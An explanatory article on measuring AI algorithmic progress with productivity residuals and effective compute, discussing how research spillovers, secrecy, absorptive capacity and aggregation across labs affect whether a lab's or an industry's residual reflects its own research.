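# Measuring AI progress by lab or by industry: research spillovers and the productivity residual

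## What a productivity residual for AI is, and whose it can be

A productivity residual is the part of a gain in output that growth in the measured inputs does not explain. Economists have calculated residuals for national economies since the 1950s. Researchers now calculate a version for artificial intelligence to distinguish progress due to more computing power for training from progress due to better methods. The calculation compares the inputs and output of one unit, which for an economy is usually a country. For AI, the unit might be one company (a "lab") or all the labs in the world together. The choice affects what the result means because labs learn a great deal from one another.

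### Growth accounting

The standard method comes from a 1957 article by the economist Robert Solow. As Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, sets out, Solow began with a production function, Q = A × F(K, L). Output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a multiplier A, which raises the output that any given quantities of capital and labour yield. Put into growth rates, this becomes:

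growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They can serve as weights if each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. In American private business from 1948 to 1996, for example, output grew by 3.4% a year, labour input by 1.4% and capital by 3.7%. If capital's share is a third, the inputs account for about 2.2 percentage points of the growth. The residual is the remaining 1.2 points, which is calculated by subtraction and not observed directly.

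Moses Abramovitz, one of the first economists to calculate a residual, called it a "measure of our ignorance". Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalls that the pioneers found their large residuals embarrassing and then attributed them to technical change. Hulten thinks the label "technical change" is generally wrong. A residual also contains measurement error, the effect of any omitted input, and changes in how people organise work. The only gains it includes are those that required no additional measured inputs, which Hulten compares to manna from heaven. If research spending is already counted as an input, the residual excludes the technical change that spending pays for.

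### Effective compute

In the AI version, the input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a lab uses to train a model. Output is harder to measure because capability has no natural unit like dollars, so researchers express it in compute as well. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes the resulting measure, effective compute, as a way of converting algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute.

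METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more exact definition. Take an earlier, weaker model and a later, stronger one. The gain in effective compute between them is the factor by which compute would have had to grow to reach the later model's performance with the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed, allowing a team about three months to adapt to the larger scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, writes effective compute as a product, which in symbols is E = A × C. Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the lab's methods relative to a base year, with "methods" covering the choice of training data as well as algorithms. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so in logarithms:

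growth of A = growth of E − growth of C

Suppose a lab trained its old model with 10^25 operations and its new one with 4 × 10^25. The lab's researchers extend a rough curve of how capability rose with compute under the old methods, and estimate that those methods would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations to match the new model. Effective compute has grown 12-fold and training compute 4-fold, so the residual is 12 ÷ 4, or 3-fold. Effective compute doubled about 3.6 times. The larger training run accounts for two of those doublings, and better methods account for the other 1.6.

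The 3 in this example is a compute factor: the number of times more compute a reference method, here the old one, would need to reach the same capability. Researchers without access to a lab's records have to estimate compute factors statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted the benchmark scores of 809 language models to their training compute, with further terms for the period of release and the developer. The compute coefficient is the improvement in score that a tenfold increase in compute buys, so it can serve as an exchange rate for every other effect in the equation:

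compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ compute coefficient)

Mertens and colleagues measure performance as the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times more compute adds 0.789 on this scale. Models released from mid-2024 to early 2025 score 0.692 higher than models from late 2022 to mid-2023 with the same compute and the same kind of developer. That gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or about 7.5.

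All of this depends on E = A × C, which assumes that a better method is worth the same factor at every scale of training. Solow makes a similar assumption, that his A raises output by the same proportion at every combination of capital and labour, and Hulten calls it a strong one. The gains from some AI methods do vary with scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab could therefore show a growing residual, measured against the LSTM, by training larger Transformers without any new ideas. How much this matters in practice is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues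 that the distortion is small if labs measure their progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on how capability is measured. Redwood Research cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to predict text at a given accuracy about threefold a year. Epoch AI's later best guess, which also covers the training that follows this text-prediction stage, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. These figures describe the whole field, and the interval is too wide to support a specific number for any one lab.

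### Two readings of one number

As a description, the lab's threefold residual means that the lab now needs a third of the compute it once needed for the same capability. That holds whether the lab's own staff worked out the new methods, read about them in a competitor's paper or hired the person who invented them. Someone who wants to know what the lab could build today with a given stock of chips can therefore use the number without asking where the methods came from.

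The equation E = A × C leaves out research effort, since C counts only the operations in the training run. The threefold gain alone therefore doesn't show how productive the lab's research is, or that the lab's own staff and experiments produced the gain, though people often read it both ways. The usual remedy is to add effort afterwards. Epoch AI describes a measure of the returns to research, r, in which each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If the lab doubled its cumulative effort while its efficiency tripled, r is about 1.6.

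In the models that Epoch AI reviews, the loop of AI systems improving AI systems accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if r is below 1. The calculation for the lab assumes that its own effort produced the whole tripling. If outside research supplied so much of the gain that the lab's own work accounts for less than a doubling, r falls below 1, and the lab's record suggests that the loop would fizzle out.

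Economists call a gain of this kind, which one organisation gets from another's research without paying its full cost, a research spillover. Spillovers cast doubt on the research-productivity reading of the residual but don't affect the descriptive reading. In theory, they can be large. Hulten describes a growth model in which each producer's investment in knowledge also raises everyone else's output, and the residual in that model is entirely spillover. How much to subtract for a given AI lab is harder to determine, because a lab also has to put effort into using what others have found.

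### The possible units

METR's definition refers to the algorithms "available" when the earlier model was developed, but one lab can have a method that no other lab knows about. The definition therefore needs to specify whose algorithms count. Mertens and colleagues use an equation with separate terms for the progress all developers share, each developer's average advantage (the company effect), and the remainder for each model.

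The smallest unit is a single model compared with a predecessor, and the result depends heavily on which predecessor one picks. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute (C) than the lab's earlier GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Because C fell, the residual between those two models is larger than the gain in effective compute.

A whole lab's residual tracks its models over time. It rises both when the staff discover something and when the lab adopts methods already in use elsewhere. Productivity economists face the same problem in distinguishing an advance in best practice from a move towards it. Hulten notes that a developing country may have faster productivity growth than a rich one because it starts from a lower level and can import technology. A lab that starts behind is in a similar position, so its high residual may reflect how far behind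 it was.

When a country's labs are measured together, what they learn from each other counts as internal to the group. What Chinese labs learn from American ones, or the reverse, still comes from outside. A measure of the world industry includes every lab, but it leaves out universities and volunteer open-source developers unless the accountant adds them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a growth account for the field in which, over about ten years, better algorithms multiplied effective compute by more than 10,000, while growth in compute itself multiplied it by about ten million. One lab's success does not imply industry-wide gains of this kind. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, makes the general point that gains at individual firms raise productivity across an economy only if they spread or if resources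 move to the most efficient firms.

The last candidate is the frontier series, the best capability score that any lab has reached at each date. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with 166 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. When margins are this small, the record can pass from one lab to another, so successive points in the series may come from labs with quite different methods. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. To calculate a residual from this growth in capability, researchers would need the training compute of each record-holder, which labs often don't disclose.

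Mixing labs within one calculation can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that treating this as a month's progress gives a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. A constant difference in efficiency between the two labs would produce the same figure even if neither had made any progress. The same problem affects serious estimates in less visible ways. One of the studies behind Epoch AI's range assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date, which a co-author now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than that study's estimate.

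### How methods pass between labs

Labs publish papers, which their competitors read. Some also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, study and build on. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. A lab that sees a rival's product do something new learns that it is possible, and can imitate it even if the rival keeps the method secret. Labs also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The compute that went into the stronger model normally does not appear in C, so the copying lab's residual goes up.

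### Why the unit matters now

People now use residuals as evidence when they argue about whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's 2025 definition of effective compute comes from a survey on that question. In it, 8 experts and 10 experienced forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

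Much of the newest evidence comes from inside single labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns one company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the record of 13 OpenAI models, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in reply, gives the matching curve for Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tests public models instead, so its results are evidence about what AI can do and only indirectly about any one lab's research.

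When a lab's progress speeds up, its own AI tools are one of several possible causes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes greater research effort, including the work that AI now does, from greater progress per unit of effort, and thinks the recent speed-up contains some of both. Ideas from other labs could raise progress per unit of effort without any change in the lab's own abilities. Anthropic behaves as though such ideas would help competitors a good deal. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

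## How other labs' research enters one lab's residual

A lab can get better methods from its own research and from other people's. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, modeled both sources. He had ordinary companies in mind, but the model applies to AI labs with few changes.

### The knowledge pool

In simplified notation, the model is:

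Y = B × X^(1−γ) × K^γ × P^μ

Y is a company's output, X is its ordinary inputs, such as labour and machines, and B is a constant. K is the knowledge from the company's own past research. P is the pool, which Griliches defines as the sum of the knowledge of all companies in the industry. A 1% increase in K raises output by about γ%, and a 1% increase in P raises it by about μ%. The company pays for X and K but gets most of P free.

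For an AI lab, the thing to explain is growth in A, the efficiency of its methods. In logarithms, the equivalent equation for lab i is:

growth of A = own research + (share absorbed × others' research) + error

Own research here means the efficiency gain from the lab's own staff and experiments. Others' research is the gain from the outside knowledge pool in the same period, and the lab absorbs some fraction of it. The error covers luck and mismeasurement.

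A single share is a simplification, because labs don't borrow equally from everyone. Two AI labs that train similar models, or that often hire each other's staff, presumably absorb more from each other than from a university group working on something else. Griliches proposed a separate weight for each pair of industries, which would shrink as the technological distance between them grew. He admitted that this distance is hard to define, since it is unclear, for example, whether leather is closer to food or to textiles. Applying his approach to ten labs would also require 90 weights, because each lab can borrow from nine others.

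Griliches also distinguished borrowed ideas from purchased inputs that are worth more than they cost. Companies that bought computers became more productive partly because computers improved faster than official price statistics showed. Griliches regarded this as a measurement problem, not a true spillover. Effective-compute accounting avoids much of this problem because it measures C in operations rather than dollars, so gains from better chips are counted in C. Gains from an outside supplier's training data are still counted in A.

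Some models of AI research have no term for the pool. In one equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the improvement in a firm's algorithms depends on their current quality, the firm's research labour and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Suppose that an analyst applies a simple equation of this kind to a lab that does in fact borrow. Let ρ be the true gain from one unit of the lab's research effort. Ignoring the error term, the analyst divides growth by effort and gets:

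measured productivity = ρ + (share absorbed × others' research) ÷ own effort

The second term is work done outside the lab. The analyst's equation omits it, so the analyst counts it as the productivity of the lab's own researchers.

With data from many years, the analyst would fit a line relating growth to effort, and the slope would come out as:

estimated ρ = true ρ + share absorbed × (covariance of own effort and others' research ÷ variance of own effort)

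If others' research is constant, its covariance with the lab's own effort is zero. The inflow then raises the fitted line without changing its slope, and the estimate of ρ is correct. If the lab and its rivals expand together, as labs do in a boom, the estimate attributes the effects of both the lab's and its rivals' research to the lab's effort.

The same bias appears in older industries. Eberhardt, Helmers and Strauss (2011), in *Do Spillovers Matter When Estimating Private Returns to R&D?*, studied 12 manufacturing industries in ten rich countries from 1980 to 2005. An industry's own research appeared to have a high return when they ignored spillovers, but a modest one at best when they allowed for influences that industries share. Millo (2019), in *Private returns to R&D in the presence of spillovers, revisited*, repeated the analysis with different software and confirmed the main findings,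 with some corrections to the calculations. The drop in the estimated return does not measure spillovers alone, because the shared influences also include events such as recessions.

### Two labs that learn from each other

In an invented example, a leading lab's own research adds 0.4 a year to the natural logarithm of its efficiency, and a follower's own research adds 0.2 to its. A gain of 0.4 multiplies efficiency by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Each lab also absorbs half of the gain that the other's research produces.

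| | Own research | Absorbed from the other lab | Residual | Residual per unit of own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Follower | 0.2 | ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Follower, once the leader is more secretive | 0.2 | ¼ × 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

If both labs need the same effort to produce a unit of their own research, they are equally good at research. The follower still looks 60% more productive because it is small relative to the pool of research it draws on.

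Now suppose the leader stops publishing, and the follower can absorb only a quarter of the leader's research. The follower's residual falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Its own research hasn't changed, but an outsider could easily conclude that its researchers were running out of ideas. The leader's residual stays at 0.5, so the gap between the two labs doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

An analyst can misread a speed-up in the same way. If new AI tools raise the leader's own research from 0.4 to 0.6 and the follower still absorbs half of it, the follower's residual rises from 0.4 to 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the follower might credit AI tools there, even if the follower had none.

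The arithmetic assumes that the labs have distinct ideas. If the leader has already found everything the follower finds, the leader gains nothing from the follower, only half of the leader's research is new to the follower, and the residuals are 0.4 and 0.3. The example also assumes that labs absorb ideas within the year. With a longer delay, the follower's residual would partly reflect the leader's research from an earlier year, and secrecy would affect it only after a delay. Finally, the example assumes that labs pass on only their own discoveries and that a method is worth as much to the lab that copies it as to the lab that invented it. That last assumption is doubtful for methods whose value grows with the scale of training.

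Secrecy might also reduce the follower's own research, which the example holds fixed. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares open and non-disclosure phases within the same competitions. In its model, participants who can see the leading solution make more incremental improvements to it. If AI labs work this way, a follower that cannot see the leader's methods makes fewer improvements of its own, and its residual falls below 0.3.

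### Drawing on a backlog

In the example, the follower absorbs a share of the leader's new ideas each year. A lab that is behind can also adopt older ideas that it has not yet used. Economists usually model this as a share of the gap between the follower and the leader. In a 2015 review, Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, give a version for countries, where productivity grows through a country's own innovation and through imitation, which closes part of its distance from the world frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a similar equation for AI developers:

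follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that closes each period through the spread of algorithms. If the follower overtakes the leader, the second term drops to zero.

In this version, the follower's residual equals the leader's in the long run, however much or little research the follower does. Suppose the leader advances by 0.4 a year without help, the follower's own research adds 0.2 a year, and δ is ½ per year. The gap settles at 0.4, because the follower then gains 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4 a year and keeps pace. If the follower's own research adds only 0.1 a year, the gap settles at 0.6 and the follower again gains 0.4 a year. Aghion and Jaravel describe the same outcome for countries with a low rate of innovation, which fall behind and then grow as fast as the frontier.

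An analyst would therefore learn more about the follower's research from the size of the gap than from the growth rate. To reach the same capability, the follower needs about 1.5 times the leader's compute when the gap is 0.4 and about 1.8 times when it is 0.6. This comparison works only if δ is the same in both cases.

In this model, secrecy temporarily lowers the follower's residual, even if neither lab's research changes. If δ halves to one quarter, the follower's gain first falls to 0.3 a year, as in the table. The gap then widens to 0.8, at which point the follower again gains 0.4 a year.

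The gap equation leaves out anything the leader learns from the follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that spillovers run in both directions, since labs with a lot of compute read the academic literature and can copy open-weight models from smaller rivals. A lab can also be ahead in one area and behind in another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers keep distinct relative strengths, even though they tend to improve more where they lag. The gap model is probably a better fit for a lab that is behind in nearly everything than for two labs close to the frontier.

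### Copying takes research

The discussion so far has assumed that the follower absorbs ideas at no cost. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Their *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) described the ability to learn from others as recognising the value of outside information, taking it in and putting it to commercial use. This ability depends largely on what a company already knows, which comes partly from its own research. In their model, a company's new knowledge is its own research plus the share of outside knowledge it can absorb, and that share depends on its own research.

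Suppose the share of the leader's research that the follower absorbs is 2.5 times the follower's own research. With own research of 0.2, the follower absorbs half of the leader's 0.4, as before, and its residual is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If it cuts its own research to 0.1, it absorbs only a quarter, and its residual is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. With no research of its own, it absorbs nothing and its residual is zero.

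How much of the original 0.4 the follower owes to its own work depends on which research is removed. Without the leader's research, the follower would still gain 0.2, which suggests that half is due to its own work. If the follower closed its research department, it would gain nothing, which suggests that all of it is. Subtracting the 0.2 that came from outside covers only the first case. In this version, the follower would lose two units of progress for each unit of its own research it cut, so the table's figure of 2.0 per unit of own research, which looked like an error, correctly measures that loss. The same figure would badly overstate what the follower could achieve alone, or after it had overtaken every lab it was learning from.

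How much this matters depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expect a company's own research to matter more when findings are complex, build on earlier findings or exist mainly as unwritten know-how. A fast-moving field also requires a larger staff just to keep up. When anyone can use the knowledge without special expertise, a company's research has no effect on how much it absorbs, and simple subtraction works. Downloading a well-documented open-weight model is close to this case, while working out a rival's secret training method from its product's behaviour is much harder.

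Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory with data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. Their regressions supported the idea that the ease of learning affects how companies' research spending responds to outside knowledge and to leaks of their own knowledge. The dependent variable was spending, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much knowledge companies absorbed.

Epoch AI's evidence on AI labs is also indirect. Epoch reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and concludes that they still have to pay for experiments despite borrowing from other labs. That seems right, but the spending figures don't separate experiments that reproduce rivals' methods from experiments that test new ones. Copying also takes time, since a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might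 still need about three months to train a model with it.

Absorptive capacity also makes it harder to predict how secrecy affects research spending. Economists traditionally expected leaks to discourage research, because competitors share the benefits. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks can also encourage it, because they give a company more to gain from being able to understand its rivals' research. If the leader becomes secretive, the follower might do more research to replace what it can no longer copy, or it might do less because its researchers have less to learn from.

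### Why the pool is hard to estimate

The obvious remedy is to estimate how much each lab absorbs, but residuals alone don't contain enough information. Return to the simple example, in which absorption costs nothing. Suppose that an outsider knows the two residuals exactly, 0.5 and 0.4, and also knows that the labs absorb equal shares of each other's research. The outsider doesn't know the size of the share. Solving the two growth equations gives a different answer for each possible value:

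| Share absorbed | Leader's own research | Follower's own research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |

The follower may be doing four-fifths as much research as the leader, or none. Ten more years of the same residuals would not help.

The economist Charles Manski calls a general form of this difficulty the reflection problem. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another or because they face similar conditions. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however often they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

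Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analysed the problem formally. In a simplified version for labs, β is the strength of the group's influence, z is a measured characteristic of the lab, such as its research effort, and c is the effect of z:

lab's growth = β × group's average growth + c × z + error

Averaging over the group and rearranging gives:

group's average growth = c × average z ÷ (1 − β)

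The group's average is therefore not independent information, because it is built from the same z that explains the individual labs. If all labs belong to one group, the average is also the same for each of them in any given year, so its effect cannot be distinguished from that of a constant. Griliches had made this point about the knowledge pool. Comparing companies within one industry cannot reveal the pool's effect, because they all have access to the same pool.

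Comparisons over time provide more variation, but other conditions also change over time. When a new generation of chips arrives, every lab can run more experiments for the same money, and all labs may do more research at once. A new coding tool that all labs can buy would have a similar effect. A variable for other labs' research would then rise along with each lab's residual, which could look like evidence of borrowing even if no lab had used another's ideas. Eberhardt and colleagues warn that a statistically significant spillover variable may only reflect shared conditions of this kind.

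Eberhardt and colleagues use averages across all the industries in the sample to absorb any common influence, and let each industry respond to it by a different amount. This can improve the estimate of the effect of an industry's own research, but it doesn't separate borrowed ideas from common shocks. The method also needs a lot of data. Their sample had 119 country-industry pairs, with an average of about 22 years of observations each. There are far fewer frontier AI labs, and most have a much shorter history.

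Labs' tendency to catch up in their weak areas is similarly hard to interpret. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* estimates a coefficient of 0.48 for the relation between how far a developer lags in a category and how much it then improves, with a positive estimate for 10 of 12 developers. Borrowing from the leaders would produce this pattern, but so would putting more of a lab's own researchers on its weakest areas. The study finds that the pattern has more to do with a developer's own weaknesses than with unusually strong rivals, which fits the reassignment of researchers somewhat better but doesn't rule out borrowing.

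Causation can also run from results to research. A lab with a successful model earns revenue and attracts investors, and it spends some of the money on more researchers and experiments. Griliches warned that an analyst who neglects this may report an effect of research on output that is mostly an effect of output on research.

To measure these spillovers, researchers need information from outside the residuals. Manski shows that they must know in advance who belongs to whose reference group, which here means which labs learn from which. An outside event that changes some labs' research but not others' would also help. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in American tax incentives as such an event and concluded that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. In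 AI, a lab's sudden decision to stop publishing might work, if nothing else important changed at the same time.

Without such information, an analyst can still state a range. Manski recommends starting with the conclusions that hold under weak assumptions and then showing what each stronger assumption adds. In the two-lab example, if the labs absorb equal shares, the leader's own research must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and the follower's between 0 and 0.4. If the shares can differ, the leader's own research could be as low as 0.1.

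### When one lab's residual remains sound

The residual still describes a lab's efficiency, whoever had the ideas. It can also be sound evidence about changes in the lab's own research if the inflow from outside is constant. Suppose that the follower takes in 0.2 from outside every year and its residual rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Its own research must have risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The analyst can calculate this increase of 0.1 without knowing the size of the inflow, but can't calculate the level of the lab's own research. However, the inflow can change even when the pool of outside research is steady. If the follower absorbs more when it does more research, as in the absorptive-capacity example, a rise in its residual to 0.5 means that its own research has risen only to 0.25. The rest of the increase comes from better use of the leader's work.

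The other sound case is when someone has measured the inflow of outside research. A lab that records which of its methods came from outside, and how much compute each one saves, can subtract those savings from its residual. The remainder estimates how much the lab's own ideas contributed, but not how much progress it would have lost with fewer researchers.

Analysts without such records sometimes use figures for the whole field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates the return to research by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency, taken from studies of many developers' models, with growth in research inputs such as frontier labs' staff. This avoids having to decide which lab learned what from whom. But if universities and smaller developers contribute to the efficiency gains and their effort grows more slowly than the frontier labs', a calculation that counts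 only the frontier labs' effort overstates the growth of total effort and understates the return.

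## What changes when labs are added up into an industry

Even a figure for the whole field depends on how the analyst combines the labs, and different methods give different answers.

### One idea in two residuals

In the two-lab example, the leader's residual of 0.5 and the follower's of 0.4 add up to 0.9, but the labs' own research produced only 0.6 of new ideas (0.4 + 0.2). The remaining 0.3 is ideas counted twice, once in the residual of the lab that had them and again in the residual of the lab that borrowed them.

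An average looks more reasonable than a sum but has the same flaw. It starts at 0.45. When the leader turns secretive and the follower's residual drops to 0.3, the average falls to 0.40, although the labs invent exactly as much as before. For n labs that each absorb the same share of all the others' research:

average residual = average own research × (1 + share absorbed × (n − 1))

If two labs invent 0.6 between them, the average can range from 0.3, if they share nothing, to 0.6, if they share everything. If ten labs invent the same total, the range is 0.06 to 0.6. An industry residual therefore mixes invention with diffusion, the spread of existing ideas. The more labs there are, the more diffusion can change the residual.

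### Three industry figures

The simplest industry figure is a weighted average of the labs' residuals. The 0.45 above gives the labs equal weight. If the analyst weights them by compute and the leader has three-quarters of it, the average is about 0.48. The analyst can also treat the industry as one lab and divide its pooled output by its pooled compute. The frontier series covers only the lab in the lead.

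The table compares the three for two labs that start the year with equal compute and equal efficiency.

| | Leader open | Leader secretive |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas in the industry | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of the labs' residuals | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Pooled output ÷ pooled compute | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Frontier (leader only) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the three figures recovers the 0.60. Secrecy doesn't change the frontier figure, because in this example secrecy hurts only the follower. But the frontier figure still includes the 0.1 that the leader borrowed.

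The pooled figure matches the average here only because neither lab's share of the compute changes. If a leader gets twice as much out of each operation as the follower, and its share of the industry's compute rises from a half to three-quarters, pooled efficiency rises by 17% without any new method or borrowing. A more basic difficulty is that capability doesn't add up the way dollars do. Two labs that each train a model with 10^26 operations of effective compute have two similar models, not one model as capable as 2 × 10^26 operations would produce. Pooled output makes sense for revenue, or for the amount of work that models do, but not for benchmark scores.

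Frontier analysis uses the average and the frontier together. As Hulten describes it, economists fit a boundary around the best performers and split each change in productivity into a shift of the boundary and a change in the distance from it. The average gain of 0.45 is then a frontier gain of 0.50 minus 0.05 for the follower slipping behind. After the leader turns secretive, the split is 0.50 minus 0.10, which correctly shows that the follower has lost ground while the frontier has moved as before. Hulten warns that measurement error can put a data point beyond the true frontier, so the fitted boundary follows the error. A series of record benchmark scores has the same weakness, since the highest of many noisy scores is often a lucky one.

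### Purchases and free ideas

Ordinary industries pose a different double-counting problem, because they buy from one another. Domar (1961), in *On the Measurement of Technological Change*, proposed a way to add up sectors' residuals in this case, and Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that it works. Each sector's residual gets a weight:

Domar weight = value of everything the sector sells ÷ value of all sales to final customers

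In a simple example, a data-labelling company sells $40 million of services to a lab, which sells $100 million of AI services to the public. Final sales are $100 million, so the lab's weight is 1 and the labelling company's is 0.4. If each becomes 10% more efficient, the total gain is 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 14%. The weights add up to more than one because the labelling company's gain gives the lab more to work with, on top of the lab's own improvement. The labelling company's gain isn't counted twice, because the lab's accounts record the extra labelling as an input, which the lab's residual excludes.

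The proof assumes competitive markets, in which the price the lab pays for a unit of labelling equals what one more unit is worth to it. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, presents the result as a first-order approximation, which is exact only for very small changes. A threefold gain in efficiency is large enough to introduce error, which an analyst can reduce by recalculating the weights often.

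Domar's weights don't remove the overlap between the two labs, because the follower paid nothing for the leader's ideas and so its accounts contain no purchase to subtract. If the leader had charged their full value, the 0.2 that the follower absorbs would count as an input, and the follower's residual would be 0.2 instead of 0.4. A lab that trains on a rival's outputs is in between, because it may pay for access but not for the research behind the model. Hulten's proof also assumes that a sector's output equals what final customers buy plus what other sectors use. This is true of an hour of labelling but not of a training method, because the leader still has all of the method after the follower copies it. Domar knew that such unpaid benefits end up in the total, and his list of what a residual contains includes "external economies", an older term that covers spillovers.

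For two labs of equal size that sell only to the public, the Domar weights are a half each and the total is again 0.45. This total correctly measures how much more the industry can produce from the same inputs, which is what Domar and Hulten were asking, because an idea used at two labs improves the products of both. Counting the idea at both labs is a mistake only if someone reads the total as a measure of new ideas.

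Hulten also distinguishes the productivity change that originates in a sector from the full impact of that change, which includes the extra inputs it makes possible. For the United States from 1948 to 1966, he calculated that productivity gains explained 34% of growth by the usual method and 64% once he credited them with the investment they had brought about. Something similar probably happens in AI, where better models bring in revenue that labs spend on compute. Growth accounting counts that compute in C, so even a well-measured industry residual may understate the contribution of better methods.

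### What pooling cures and what it leaves

Pooling the labs fixes the problem that made the follower look so productive, because when one lab's research raises another's efficiency, the industry total includes both the effort and the gain. In the earlier table, the residual per unit of own research was 1.25 for the leader and 2.0 for the follower, although the true value was 1. Dividing by the industry's total research of 0.6 instead gives 0.75 for the average residual of 0.45 and about 0.83 for the frontier residual of 0.5. These figures are too low because they count all of the industry's research, while only part of it reaches any one lab.

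Ideas also continue to flow in from outside the industry, and its boundary is hard to draw because some universities and open-source developers work on the same models as the companies. Epoch AI lists Peking University as a co-developer of DeepSeek Coder and Tsinghua University as a co-developer of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. The StarCoder 2 models come from Hugging Face, ServiceNow, Nvidia and BigCode, an open research collaboration. Counting such models but not the academics' and volunteers' effort makes the companies' research look more productive than it is.

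Nvidia is an awkward case because it also makes chips. If the industry boundary excludes chip makers, a faster chip counts as more compute. If it includes them, the inputs would be something like dollars or engineers, and the same chip would raise the residual. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition closer to the second. It includes gains in hardware efficiency in effective compute, along with better algorithms and data, so a developer's effective compute grows even if its spending doesn't.

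National totals raise similar questions. Epoch AI assigns Google DeepMind to both the United Kingdom and the United States. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the September 2026 analysis, every record-holder in Epoch's frontier series came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the world's frontier series is also the series for American and British labs. Labeling it "world" or "American and British" doesn't change the scores, only whether ideas from labs such as DeepSeek count as imports.

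When labs are pooled, duplicated research also lowers measured research productivity. If the follower discovers only what the leader already knows, the industry produces 0.4 of new ideas instead of 0.6 for the same effort, so its research productivity is a third lower even though no lab's researchers are any worse. Whether to count the duplicated effort depends on the purpose. A forecast for the industry as it now works should include it, because competing labs will keep repeating each other's experiments. An estimate of what a single lab could do with ten times the research effort should probably leave most of it out, since a lab can avoid repeating its own work. Some duplication is useful if reproducing a rival's result is how a lab learns to use it. Secrecy presumably increases duplication, so a more secretive industry would look as though new ideas were becoming harder to find.

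The other cost of pooling is the loss of data. Ten labs over five years provide fifty annual observations, and one industry provides five.

### Epoch AI's frontier series

Epoch AI's frontier series has most of these problems. Epoch fits two straight lines to record scores on its capabilities index, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for earlier, non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning record rose by 6 points a year and the reasoning record by 14. The reasoning line also starts nearly 5 points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The lines are fitted to only 10 and 13 models.

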